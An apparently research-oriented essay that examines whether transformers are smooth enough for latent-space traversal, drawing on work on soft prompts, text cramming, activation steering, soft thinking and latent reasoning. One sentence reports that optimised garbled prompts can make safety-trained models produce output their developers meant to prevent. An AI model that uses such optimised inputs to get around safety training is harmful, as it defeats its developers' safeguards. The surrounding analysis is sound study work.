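Replacing real tokens gave far less control, since the experimenter had to choose about 8 input tokens to force one output token. Per bit, though, tokens were more efficient, requiring 8.3 input bits for each output bit compared with 21.7 for vectors. Fort suggests this is because the model was trained on tokens, not arbitrary vectors. He also notes that the model may not use all 16 bits of every number. If only about 6 mattered, the two ratios would be equal.

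### Why this is not evidence of steepness

Fort did not limit the size of the added vectors, so the result could end up far from the original embedding. Adam moves each coordinate by roughly the learning rate at every step, so at his learning rate of 0.1, a coordinate could move by about 30 over 300 steps. He lists size-limited changes as future work.

A function can in any case have this much reach without being steep. Suppose the vector has to stay inside a ball, and the regions for all strings of 128.4 tokens share the ball's volume equally. There are about $2^{2005}$ such strings. In 2,048 dimensions, a smaller ball with that share of the volume has a radius of

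$$2^{-2005/2048} \approx 0.51$$

times the radius of the whole. Each region could therefore be about half as wide as the entire space. Real regions need not be balls or have equal volumes, but the calculation shows how little steepness the result requires. High-dimensional space has room for an enormous number of wide regions.

Fort's account of dimensions also suggests this. If most long target strings have no region near the starting point that produces them, reaching them requires a large move.

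### Packing a whole text into one vector

Other researchers have used the same kind of search to store text. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) describes frozen language models that reproduce a text from one or more trained input vectors. One vector could hold up to 1,568 tokens with nearly perfect reconstruction. With 16 vectors, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens, or 448 per vector.

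A vector of 2,048 16-bit numbers holds 32,768 bits, enough to specify about 1,931 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256. The 448 tokens stored per vector are 23 percent of that limit, much closer to it than Fort's models came. The comparison favours the newer model because Fort's targets were random tokens, whereas a model can predict much of ordinary text without the vector. If it already gives each correct token a probability of about a tenth, the vector has to supply only 3.3 bits per token instead of 17.

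The number of bits per token also affects how wide the regions can be. For 448 tokens, the volume calculation gives regions with 8 percent of the radius of the whole space at 17 bits per token, and 60 percent at 3.3 bits per token.

A trained vector of this kind resembles the code of an autoencoder whose decoder is the frozen language model. It meets the completeness assumption, because greedy decoding from the vector alone reproduces the text. But each vector is trained separately, and nothing in training encourages similar texts to have nearby vectors. Perfect reconstruction from two vectors is therefore no evidence of what text the points between them would produce.

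*Progressive Cramming* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that such vectors represent the meaning of a text. The method lengthens the target text one token at a time until the model can no longer reproduce all of it, and searches only within a low-dimensional subspace to keep the optimisation stable. When a crammed vector replaced the text, the model lost some of its ability to do other tasks, which it should have kept if the vector encoded the text's meaning. The model also concentrated its attention on the crammed vector to a similar degree whether that vector held 32 tokens or 512. This fits a fixed mechanism for reciting text better than a representation that grows richer with length.

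### Training a soft prompt

A crammed vector serves one text. A soft prompt has to work for a whole task. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, introduced the standard method. They place a short list of trainable vectors $P$ in front of each input $x$ and keep every weight of the model fixed. For training examples with desired outputs $y$, the loss is

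$$\ell(P) = -\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid P, x, y_{<t}).$$

At each step, backpropagation calculates how the loss changes with every coordinate of $P$, and the optimiser moves $P$ in a direction that lowers it. By the chain rule, this gradient is the transposed Jacobian from $P$ to the logits multiplied by the gradient at the logits. If the model's output were flat around the starting vectors, the gradient would be zero and training could not begin. The success of soft prompts therefore shows that the output has some slope around typical starting points. Training doesn't require the slope to be small or the map to have a global Lipschitz constant.

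In tests on T5, a family of Google language models, soft prompts performed closer to training all the weights as the models grew, and matched it beyond several billion parameters. They also outperformed GPT-3 prompted with written examples by a large margin.

Soft prompts reach some goals more easily than others. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (Nordby, 2025) measures how accessible a behaviour is by the number of vectors needed to produce it. Making Pythia-70M repeat one token indefinitely was easy. The loss fell from 19.1 without a prompt to 1.81 with one vector and 0.0004 with four. Longer strings took more vectors. Even 64 vectors did not improve ordinary next-token prediction on text like the training data. In Pythia-410M, the loss was 2.64 without a prompt and 2.66 with one. This is expected, since the model had already trained on that task.

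Nordby's conditional distance is the number of vectors a behaviour requires, regardless of how far each vector moved. A behaviour that requires only one vector may still need it to lie far from any token embedding.

### Reading the vectors as words

Looking up the nearest token works badly as a way to interpret these vectors, even though they take the place of token embeddings. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) hypothesises an extreme version of this problem, in which any text of the right length, even one describing a different task, is the nearest-token reading of some soft prompt that performs almost as well as the best one. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) summarises the earlier paper's results as showing that nearest-token readings are often misleading or uninformative, and sometimes contradict the task.

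In a high-dimensional space, a vector can turn far away from a token's embedding and still be closer to it than to any other token's. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) started the vectors of their soft prompts at the embeddings of randomly sampled tokens. After training, between 84 and 100 percent of the vectors in six models still had the original token as their nearest one. In five of the models, though, the median cosine similarity between the vectors and their starting points was between 0.25 and 0.34, which corresponds to an angle of 70 to 76 degrees.

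A vector can turn that far and keep the same nearest token because the other tokens are even further away. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.016, and the best match for a given vector among 100,000 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.07. Real embeddings share some common directions, so their similarities are higher, but a cosine of 0.3 can easily be the highest. The nearest token can therefore be far from the vector and describe it poorly, and it mostly reflects where training started.

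*Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* reports that Bailey and colleagues (2023) found soft-prompt vectors in regions of the embedding space separate from those of natural language. A path between two soft prompts may therefore never pass near the kind of input the model was trained on. The vectors still produce useful output, so an input can lie outside the usual region and still be meaningful to the model.

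*Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (Patel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tokens nearest to a soft prompt's vectors look like gibberish, and that feeding them back to the model loses all of the soft prompt's benefit. The paper offers two possible explanations. One is the distance between the vectors and these tokens. The other is that the space between embeddings may be "highly jagged and unruly" because the model never trains on it.

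The experiments do not test the second explanation, which is about the function's slope. The first explanation would be enough, because even a very smooth function can give quite different outputs for a token and a vector turned 70 degrees away from it. Marro and colleagues also found that answers changed gradually between the embeddings of apples and bananas, so the function is not jagged in at least some of that space.

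The paper's own test of soft prompts is too weak to show much. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, T5-small answered 38 percent correctly without a prompt and 62 percent with the best soft prompt. With a method that forces every prompt vector to be a real token, accuracy stayed at 38 percent. The two figures add up to 100, as they would if the model always gave one answer without the soft prompt and always gave the other with it. If so, the soft prompt mainly made the model answer "yes" and did little to improve its reading.

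Patel and colleagues then searched for prompts made of real tokens and added a reward for text to which another language model assigns high probability. The reward lowered the accuracy of a five-token prompt on film reviews from 81 to 71 percent. A sample prompt found without the reward was "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly", and one found with it was "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely". The evidence for a trade-off between performance and interpretability, which they call fundamental, comes from one search method on a small model, and the more likely prompt is hardly easier to understand.

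Other methods use the model itself to describe the vectors. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* describes InSPEcT, a 2024 method that copies the hidden states that a soft prompt produces into a second prompt written to elicit a description of the task. The descriptions are often unclear, and the paper proposes a separate translation model instead.

### Real tokens can be unreadable too

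Optimised prompts made entirely of real tokens can be just as unreadable as soft prompts, so continuous space alone does not explain the unreadability. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) started from 100 ordinary instructions. For each one, they generated 100 texts with Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, then searched for a different string of tokens that made those texts as likely as possible. This is equivalent to minimising an estimate of the KL divergence between the distributions of texts that the two prompts produce.

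One original instruction was "Describe the star formation process." The search found a garbled string that mixes fragments of several languages but still contains "of stars", with a divergence from the original of 4.4. Given the generated texts, GPT-4 produced the prompt "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3. Across the 100 instructions, when the best search method started from GPT-4's prompt, it beat that prompt in 92 percent of cases.

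These divergences cover whole texts, so they are not comparable with per-token averages. Their order still shows that closeness in meaning can differ from closeness in effect on the model, since a sensible paraphrase changed the distribution of answers more than a garbled string did.

The garbled prompts also worked on other models. GPT-4 gave the highest of three ratings to 75 of the 100 answers from Google's Gemini Pro, 36 of those from Claude 3 Haiku, and more than half of those from every other model. Such wide transfer means that the prompts did not exploit only a peculiarity of Vicuna's weights. However, replacing random tokens harmed them more than it harmed the original instructions. Melamed and colleagues also note that optimised inputs can make safety-trained models produce output that their developers meant to prevent.

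These prompts all consist of embeddings used in training, though in unusual combinations. So if the tokens nearest to a soft prompt make no sense, that alone is not evidence that the model behaves erratically between embeddings.

### A prompt that makes a model check its work

Zhang and colleagues give the most detailed account of what a soft prompt changes. They wanted to transfer skills from a model that had received extra reinforcement learning (the "teacher") to the same model before that training (the "student"). They collected the teacher's correct answers and trained a soft prompt of 256 vectors to make the frozen student produce them.

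Zhang and colleagues did this for 23 combinations of model and task in mathematics, programming and computer use. In 22 of them, the prompt recovered at least 90 percent of the teacher's advantage. For many of these results, they picked the best checkpoint by its score on the same benchmarks, so the figures are somewhat optimistic. Fewer vectors were often enough. In one comparison on mathematics, two vectors recovered 51 percent, eight recovered 74 percent and 32 recovered 90 percent.

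The researchers looked more closely at a 20-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. The teacher, the student and the student with its soft prompt each answered 100 held-out mathematics problems twice. The researchers then ran all three on the same answers and compared their next-token distributions at every position. On the teacher's answers, the average KL divergence from the teacher to the student was 0.225. The soft prompt reduced it to 0.030, closing 86.8 percent of the gap.

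The prompt made the student more likely to write "But", "Check" and question marks, and less likely to write "So" and "Thus". The student had tended to state an intermediate result and move on, but with the prompt it more often questioned the result first, as the teacher did. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested whether written instructions to check the work would have the same effect.

| Placed at the start of the student's input | Share of the gap closed |
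|---|---|
| Soft prompt before training | 2% |
| Soft prompt after 40 updates | 78% |
| Soft prompt after 180 updates | 86.8% |
| Instruction to question and check each result | 2.1% |
| Longer instruction to verify by a second method | 1.6% |
| Neutral instruction to read carefully and answer | 1.1% |
| No instruction, but a higher reasoning setting | 0.0% |

The best instruction did about as well as 256 random tokens, which is what the soft prompt was before training. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the trained prompt does not encode a message that anyone could put into words.

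That conclusion goes further than the evidence. They wrote three instructions by hand, whereas the soft prompt has 737,280 adjustable numbers and was trained on thousands of the teacher's answers. A fairer comparison would use a string of real tokens optimised on the same answers, as Melamed and colleagues did for other prompts. The experiment does show that a plain description of the change in behaviour is a poor substitute for the vectors.

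When only the answer tokens could attend to the soft prompt, 80 percent of the improvement remained, compared with 33 percent when only the question tokens could. These shares add up to more than 100 percent, so their effects partly overlap. When every answer token received the same averaged information from the prompt at one early layer, the share fell from 80 to 28 percent. The prompt therefore supplies different information at different points in the answer and does more than shift every prediction in one direction. These results come from a single soft prompt and have no confidence intervals.

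### What a test of slope would measure

To turn an optimisation experiment into a test of slope, one has to limit how far the vectors may move. For a radius $\rho$, the quantity of interest is

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} \|F(x+\delta) - F(x)\|,$$

where $x$ is a real input and $F$ gives the logits. For a very small radius this is about $\rho$ times the local Lipschitz constant. Adversarial training in embedding space uses a similar search. It looks for the change within a small ball that raises the loss most, then trains the model to give the right answer despite that change.

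The radius is hard to interpret without another distance to compare it with. A natural choice is the distance between the embeddings of two tokens, because a change of that size could replace one word with another. If a change a tenth as large reverses an answer, the model is steeper than ordinary text requires, but a reversal at twice the distance would not be surprising. A gradient search may miss the worst direction, so it gives only a lower limit on the slope.

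Zhang and colleagues' results for GPT-OSS hint at a steep direction. In this model, unlike the other five, the trained soft-prompt vectors barely turned from their starting tokens, with a cosine similarity of 0.999, or an angle of about 2.6 degrees. Yet training them raised the share of the gap closed from 2 to 86.8 percent. By comparison, Heimersheim and Mendel had to rotate a hidden state in GPT-2 by about 40 degrees in a random direction before the output changed much.

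The two results are not directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues moved 256 vectors at once, in directions that training had selected for their effect. They also don't report how much the vectors' lengths changed. Length doesn't affect the first sublayer's output, but the updates that later layers add change the direction of longer vectors less, so a large change in length could account for part of the effect. This model's embeddings may also be long, so that steps of the usual size would change their direction only slightly. The hint is consistent with plateaus that are wide in most directions and narrow in a few.

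Other results from the same study suggest that optimised vectors can be robust. Zhang and colleagues trained four soft prompts separately, for mathematics, programming, science and following instructions, then prepended all four to the input of a smaller model. The average score on four benchmarks was 50.4 without a prompt, 65.4 with only the matching prompt for each benchmark, and 67.8 with all four. The prompts still worked even though each appeared alongside 768 vectors that were absent during its training.

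Part of this robustness came from training, in which the researchers put a random stretch of text before the soft prompt in half of the examples. Leaving this text out lowered the combined average from 66.6 to 64.5, with all other settings the same. As with the noise in text autoencoders, training on varied inputs made the result less sensitive to variation. But changing the surrounding text is a different test from moving the vectors themselves.

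### How a limit on slope limits reach

A soft prompt has less influence over a single attention head than its results in full models might suggest. Suppose a head gives a share $\lambda$ of its attention to the prompt. Its output is then

$$\lambda\,u_P + (1-\lambda)\,u_X,$$

where $u_P$ is the weighted average of the prompt's values and $u_X$ is the output the head would give without a prompt. The prompt can draw attention away from the text, but it cannot alter how the remaining attention divides among the text's own tokens. It can do so only in later layers, once the hidden states of those tokens have changed.

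Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, use a similar decomposition to study one-layer models. If two inputs end in the same token, the prompt adds the same vector $u_P$ in both cases, though possibly with different weights. They prove that, under a condition on the feed-forward weights, most pairs of desired outputs for such inputs cannot be produced by any prompt, whatever its length.

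For deeper models, they use Lipschitz constants to study how many input–output pairs a prompt can make a fixed transformer memorise. Let the prompt have $m_p$ vectors of length $d$, and let each of the $k$ pairs have an output of $m$ vectors. The prompt and the outputs lie in balls of radius $r$, and the model must match each output to within error $\varepsilon$.

The proof counts. If the model has a Lipschitz constant $L$ on these inputs, two prompts closer than $\varepsilon/L$ give outputs that differ by less than $\varepsilon$. For this purpose they are the same prompt. At most about $(3Lr/\varepsilon)^{d m_p}$ small balls of that radius cover all the possible prompts. There are at least $(r/3\varepsilon)^{dmk}$ clearly different lists of outputs. The share of lists that some prompt can produce is therefore at most

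$$\frac{(3Lr/\varepsilon)^{d\,m_p}}{(r/3\varepsilon)^{d\,m\,k}}.$$

Once the denominator exceeds the numerator, the share shrinks exponentially as pairs are added. The number of arbitrary pairs a prompt can store grows at most linearly with its length.

This limit depends on the constant $L$ only through its logarithm, so the argument still holds when $L$ is very large. For $r = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the table shows how many output vectors each prompt vector could control before the limit applies.

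| Lipschitz constant | Output vectors per prompt vector |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 |
| $7 \times 10^{25}$ | 19 |
| $10^{264}$ | 175 |

The second and third values of $L$ are about as large as the whole-network bounds that were useless for predicting the effect of a small edit. Here they still limit the total number of distinguishable outputs, and that limit can be compared with an experiment.

The limit applies to arbitrary output vectors. With the same $r$ and $\varepsilon$, specifying a vector of length 2,048 takes about 10,000 bits, compared with 16 or 17 for a token. So the ratio of 2.3 does not conflict with the hundreds of tokens that researchers have encoded in one vector.

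A finite vocabulary bounds the inputs of ordinary prompts, so Meyer and colleagues consider it harmless to assume bounded inputs. But gradient descent can make the vectors of a soft prompt arbitrarily long, so the radius $r$ is an extra condition on the prompt that training would have to enforce. Their model also leaves out layer normalisation, but this matters less because the proof requires only some finite constant, and a model that normalises before each sublayer has one.

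A second theorem uses the mean-field description of attention from Castin and colleagues to show that a transformer can memorise only a bounded amount, however long the prompt is. The number of pairs at which this bound takes effect grows roughly like $(2Lr)^d$. Even with $L$ and $r$ equal to 1, and the vectors of length 768 that BERT uses, this is more than $10^{231}$ pairs. The theorem therefore cannot explain failures on prompts of a few thousand tokens, although Meyer and colleagues present it as the first formal proof of why language models perform worse with long contexts.

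## Whether a lack of smoothness explains why traversal fails

A common explanation of why latent-space traversal works worse in language models than in autoencoders has three steps:

1. Traversal needs a decoder that is Lipschitz continuous.
2. Dot-product self-attention is not Lipschitz continuous.
3. Therefore traversal fails in transformers.

Step 2 is a theorem about attention over all possible inputs, but step 3 does not follow from it, and step 1 requires the wrong property.

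### From attention to the decoder

When someone edits a hidden state, the decoder is the rest of the model, from the edit to the logits. In a pre-norm transformer, this map has a finite global Lipschitz constant because normalisation bounds the inputs to attention.

An astronomically large Lipschitz constant could explain failed traversals as well as the lack of a finite one could, but only if the slopes along the path are steep. If the slope never exceeds 3 on the path, a slope of a million somewhere else makes no difference. For single attention layers on real text, Castin and colleagues mostly found local constants that grew much more slowly with sequence length than in the worst case. However, they measured these constants at real inputs, and a traversal also passes through points between them.

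A finite constant is not enough for traversal either. The output can still jump within one step if the constant is large, and it can be meaningless even if the constant is small. In *GeoLAN*, Pan and Woodard (2026) connect a Lipschitz bound to explainability and train models to spread their hidden states more evenly over the available directions. Their main theorem divides the space of hidden states into regions, each with its own meaning, and bounds how much the output can change while the states stay in their regions. The bound stops applying when a traversal leaves its region, which it has to do to get from one meaning to another.

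### When the decoder of an autoencoder is a transformer

The argument is also too broad. If dot-product attention ruled out traversal, it would do so even in an autoencoder with a transformer decoder.

Meshchaninov and colleagues compared four latent spaces built on the same frozen GPT-2. They encoded 100 random pairs of web texts, each 128 tokens long, and decoded 101 points on the line between each pair's codes, without first using a diffusion model to clean up the points. All four decoders reproduced the original texts accurately, but text decoded from the middle of the line was less fluent. Fluency fell most when GPT-2's own hidden states served as the codes, and by far the least in the space trained jointly with a diffusion model.

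All four spaces are built on the same GPT-2, so its attention cannot explain the differences between them. The decoders received the codes for all positions, so there was no unchanged context to interfere. The experiment does not show how GPT-2's own later layers would respond, because the outputs came from separately trained decoders.

A more direct test would be to train two language models that differ only in their attention, one using dot-product attention and the other using the distance-based attention that has a global Lipschitz constant, and interpolate between hidden states in both. If the argument is right, the second model's output should change much more gradually. The plateau experiments suggest that it would not. Untrained models with dot-product attention gave nearly straight curves, and in GPT-2 Large the plateaus remained when attention could no longer respond to the edit.

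### Coverage and the range of steering

Next-token training never evaluates points between real hidden states, so it does not guarantee coverage. However, a model may still handle states that it never met in training. The best evidence comes from activation steering, which adds a vector $v$ to a hidden state:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v.$$

The vector is often a contrastive direction like those in the plateau experiments. Increasing the strength $\alpha$ step by step traverses a straight line.

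Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse a simplified model in which every context has one vector $h$ and the logits are $Wh$. Suppose the model has learned the probability $p_z$ of each next token $z$ exactly. Steering then changes it to

$$p_z(\alpha) = \frac{p_z\,e^{\alpha M_z}}{\sum_k p_k\,e^{\alpha M_k}},$$

where $M_z$ is the token's average log-probability after contexts with the concept, minus its average after contexts without it. Differentiating gives

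$$\frac{d \ln p_z(\alpha)}{d\alpha} = M_z - \bar M(\alpha),$$

where $\bar M(\alpha)$ is the average of $M$ under the steered probabilities. This average rises with $\alpha$. Most tokens therefore become more likely until $\bar M$ overtakes their own $M_z$, and then less likely. Only the tokens with the highest $M_z$ keep gaining. Here is an invented example with three candidate words and steering towards joy:

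| Strength $\alpha$ | "fine" ($M=-1$) | "happy" ($M=1$) | "ecstatic" ($M=2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| 1 | 20% | 52% | 28% |
| 2 | 2% | 40% | 58% |
| 5 | 0% | 3% | 97% |

At moderate strength several joyful words are likely, and at high strength one word takes nearly all the probability. The cross-entropy (the average loss on ordinary text) at first rises in proportion to $\alpha^2$, because the unsteered model already had the right probabilities. In the example it rises by about 0.005 at a strength of 0.1 and by about 0.6 at a strength of 1.

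This model has no attention, and its logits are a Lipschitz function of the hidden state. Steering still works only over a limited range, so a limited range in a real transformer is not evidence that attention's lack of a Lipschitz constant causes the limit.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the same patterns in eleven real language models. As strength increased, the probabilities of most tokens they tracked rose and then fell, peaking at different strengths for different prompts. The concept usually became more common in sampled answers, following an S-shaped curve. Exceptions included cases where punctuation became the most likely token and the text degenerated.

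At very large strengths the cross-entropy levelled off, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove why. The final normalisation keeps only the direction of the hidden state, and the updates from later layers stay bounded, so $h + \alpha v$ ends up pointing along $v$ whatever the prompt was. The logits converge to those of the normalised steering vector. At a strength of 200, words such as "happiness" and "laughter" were among the most likely next tokens when steering towards joy. Increasing the strength further changes almost nothing, so the output is very smooth but no longer depends on the prompt.

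The effect of a strength of 200 depends on the lengths of $h$ and $v$. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore states the strength as a fraction of the hidden state's length and tests values from 0 to 1. If the steering vector is perpendicular to the hidden state, relative strengths of 0.1 and 1 turn the state by about 6 and 45 degrees, respectively. The plateaus in GPT-2 extended to about 40 degrees in random directions, which corresponds to a relative strength of 0.84.

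Answers can become incoherent at strengths not far above the useful range. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers steered the first 16 layers of Qwen3.5-27B. All 313 answers passed the coherence threshold at a strength of 1, but only 63 passed at 3 and 4 at 5. Coherence could decline gradually or drop suddenly between those strengths.

How the vector is applied also matters. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that uniform steering of Qwen3.6-27B increased cross-entropy further at higher strengths, which is consistent with a loss of coherence. Two methods with more controlled shifts avoided this further increase.

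*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) summarises a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues in which many behaviours did not respond to steering at any layer or strength, and some changed in the opposite direction. A steep decoder would not by itself explain a lack of response. More likely, the chosen vector does not represent the behaviour in the way the later layers use it.

Steering also requires less than traversal. It can succeed if the text stays fluent and shifts towards one concept, while the prompt supplies everything else. Traversal between two texts requires a series of meaningful intermediate texts.

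### Bounded change and mixed tokens

Of the three assumptions, bounded change is the closest to the one in the original argument. Plateaus make a model's output change less than expected near real hidden states and more between them, so a traversal in equal steps can miss most of the change.

Smaller steps can fix this when the output is a next-token probability distribution, but not when it is greedily decoded text. The function tanh again provides an example of the method. Instead of taking equal steps in the input from −10 to 10, one can choose inputs whose outputs are 0.1 apart. All of these inputs except the two endpoints lie between −1.47 and 1.47.

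Smaller steps do not make the intermediate outputs meaningful. Between a state that predicts "quiet" and one that predicts "a", the model might simply move probability from one word to the other. The states in between would then produce uncertainty between two continuations rather than a continuation with an intermediate meaning.

A method called soft thinking shows how models handle such mixtures over long stretches of text. Reasoning models normally write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, skip the choice of a single token during these steps. They feed back an average of the token embeddings $e_k$, weighted by their probabilities:

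$$\tilde e = \sum_k p_k\,e_k.$$

The models needed no extra training for this. QwQ-32B's average accuracy on four mathematics and science benchmarks rose from 83.84 to 86.32 percent. About two thirds of that gain came from AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 problems, so a few more correct answers accounted for much of the improvement.

Zhang and colleagues justify the method by assuming that the model's response to a mixture is roughly the mixture of its responses to the separate tokens. This approximation would be exact if the network were linear in the embedding. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, found that it is usually poor. They compared QwQ-32B's next-token distributions after a mixture, after the mixture's most likely token alone, and after its second most likely token alone. The mixture usually gave almost the same distribution as the most likely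 token.

That is partly unsurprising, because one token often has nearly all the weight. For a stricter test, Wu and colleagues picked steps where the top two tokens led to different predictions, and gave those tokens weights of 0.6 and 0.4. They then converted the hidden state after each layer into its most likely tokens. Predictions matching each token appeared in the first two or three layers. After that, the first token's predictions increasingly dominated and the second's faded. This resembles how plateaus develop over layers.

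Wu and colleagues also failed to reproduce the gain in accuracy. Their averages over eight benchmarks were:

| Model | Sampled tokens | Greedy tokens | Mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.50 | 71.57 | 72.13 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.35 | 82.64 | 80.06 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 82.99 | 76.85 | 79.21 |

The two papers used different sets of benchmarks, but Wu and colleagues ran Zhang and colleagues' implementation and averaged the small competition sets over 32 runs. Their explanation is that mixtures make a model follow its most likely token at each step, much as greedy decoding does. Adding random noise to the mixture weights improved the results.

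Either way, models can process thousands of mixed embeddings and still answer most questions correctly. *Geometric Latent Reasoning Induces Shorter Generations in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work as evidence that models handle continuous inputs in the embedding space "without breaking". This is evidence for coverage, though it is weaker if a model treats most mixtures as their main token. However, a long series of unfamiliar inputs can lead to repetition, so Zhang and colleagues stop the reasoning early once the model has been confident for several steps in a row. *SofT-GRPO* (2025), which applies reinforcement learning to noisy mixtures, also warns that models cannot use all mixtures equally well.

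### Completeness and one vector in two contexts

Even with a perfectly smooth decoder, one hidden state would not determine the output, because later attention layers also use the hidden states at other positions. Suppose we copy the hidden state after the first layer from the last position of "The house at the end of the street was very" to the last position of "The soup tasted very". After one layer, this vector probably encodes little more than the word "very". Later layers combine it with information about a street in the first prompt and about soup in the second, so the likely next words will differ even though the vector is the same.

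The attention formula gives the same result when each token is a single number. Suppose the vector at the last position is 1 and there is one earlier token. If the earlier token is 3, the scores are 1 and 3, and attention returns about 2.76. If the earlier token is −3, the scores are 1 and −3, and attention returns about 0.93. The vector at the last position is the same in both cases, so it does not determine the output on its own.

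This is also why the far end of the path was artificial when Janiak and colleagues interpolated between unrelated passages.

After the final layer, the last hidden state determines the next token's distribution, since only normalisation and the unembedding remain. But editing it affects later text only through the choice of that one token. To produce the token after that, the model again attends to the original prompt in every layer. Moving the hidden states at all positions after a middle layer has a similar limitation, because new tokens also pass through the earlier layers, where the prompt's states are unchanged. Replacing the input vectors avoids this limitation, which is why a crammed vector with no other prompt can determine a whole text.

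Context can also change how strongly a model responds to the same kind of edit. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that the size of the response varied substantially between prompts. The starting hidden states also differed, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of context.

### Models trained to use continuous vectors

Coverage improves when training includes the vectors in question. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) tested one such method, Coconut, on GPT-2 in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. In Coconut, the model feeds its last hidden state back as the next input. This vector, which they call a continuous thought, need not lie near any token embedding.

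Coconut's training starts with ordinary written reasoning. At stage $k$, continuous thoughts replace the first $k$ written steps, and the loss covers only the remaining text. The thoughts therefore have to help with later steps but don't have to reproduce the text they replaced. Coconut outperformed written reasoning on a task that requires finding a path through a graph of logical relations.

*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a successor, CODI, which also trains the model to match some hidden states of a teacher that reasons in text. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that, in models with up to 8 billion parameters, latent thoughts can be steered and their geometry closely mirrors that of written reasoning.

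These models still use dot-product attention, so its lack of a Lipschitz constant does not prevent them from learning to use new kinds of vectors. But neither training method requires the model to produce sensible output at points between two thoughts.

How much the models rely on the thoughts is also uncertain. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, trained several GPT-2 models and removed the thoughts at test time. One control replaced continuous thoughts with learned tokens and fed no hidden states back. Another was a version of Coconut that sometimes trained on examples from other stages. The table gives accuracy in percent.

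| Model | Graph task | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut with mixed stages | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Learned tokens, no feedback | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

On the graph task, Coconut did just as well without its thoughts. Hao and colleagues had interpreted these thoughts as a search over several paths at once, but Aswal and colleagues found similar patterns in the control without feedback. On arithmetic, removing the thoughts reduced Coconut's accuracy sharply. Some of that loss may come from an unfamiliar input format, since the version trained on mixed stages improved when the thoughts were removed.

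A second experiment by Aswal and colleagues tests completeness. They ran a model on one problem, then on another with a different answer, and copied hidden states from the first run into the second. They scored how much of the first run's output distribution returned, with 0 meaning none and 1 meaning all of it. On arithmetic, copying a single thought restored little. Copying all the thoughts restored much more, and for Coconut and CODI it worked better than copying the prompt's states. On the graph task, copying the prompt's states restored a great deal, but copying the thoughts restored nothing. The location of the information therefore depends on the task, and even in models built to reason with continuous vectors, one vector usually carries only part of it.

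### Different prompts, different hidden states

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that the map from prompts to hidden states at the last position is almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts give different hidden states. This theorem may also seem to support traversal.

For two given prompts, they treat the squared distance between the final hidden states as a function of the model's weights. With the usual components this function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. Some choice of weights gives the two prompts different final hidden states, so the function is not zero everywhere. Random starting weights therefore give the prompts different final hidden states with probability one, and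 they prove that this still holds after a finite number of gradient steps.

They also looked for collisions, where two prompts produce identical states. They found none among 100,000 prompts in about 5 billion comparisons per model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance after the first layer was 0.001, well above their collision threshold of one millionth. They then appended every possible token to each of ten prompts with very similar states, and again found no collision in more than 343 billion comparisons per model.

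Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers a prompt from the hidden states at all its positions in one layer. It tries candidate tokens for the first position until one produces the observed state, then moves on to the next position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's hidden states, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt. The theorem implies that the last state alone identifies the prompt, but recovering the prompt efficiently from that state remains unsolved.

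The last hidden state is still incomplete, even though it identifies the prompt during an ordinary run and the prompt determines the output distribution. The later layers get the context from the other positions instead of reconstructing the prompt from that state, so the output changes if the same state appears in another context.

The theorem also does not cover points between the states of real prompts. With a finite vocabulary and a maximum length, there are only finitely many prompts, and so finitely many such states. Any function on a finite set of distinct points is Lipschitz, because there are only finitely many ratios of output distance to input distance. A library could give every book a random catalogue number and find each book from its number without error, but a number halfway between two books' numbers would not belong to a book about both subjects.

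SIPIT illustrates the difference. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that it still recovers the exact prompt if the error in each state is less than half the smallest distance between the candidates for that position. Used as a decoder, it would therefore return the same prompt throughout a neighbourhood of each real state, but it would not be guaranteed to return a sensible prompt outside that neighbourhood.

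The network is not injective over arbitrary continuous vectors. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that normalisation, attention and the linear maps in transformers can all send different inputs to the same output. It considers language models invertible only when the inputs are restricted. A search over unrestricted vectors may find one that reproduces a model's output without resembling the original input.

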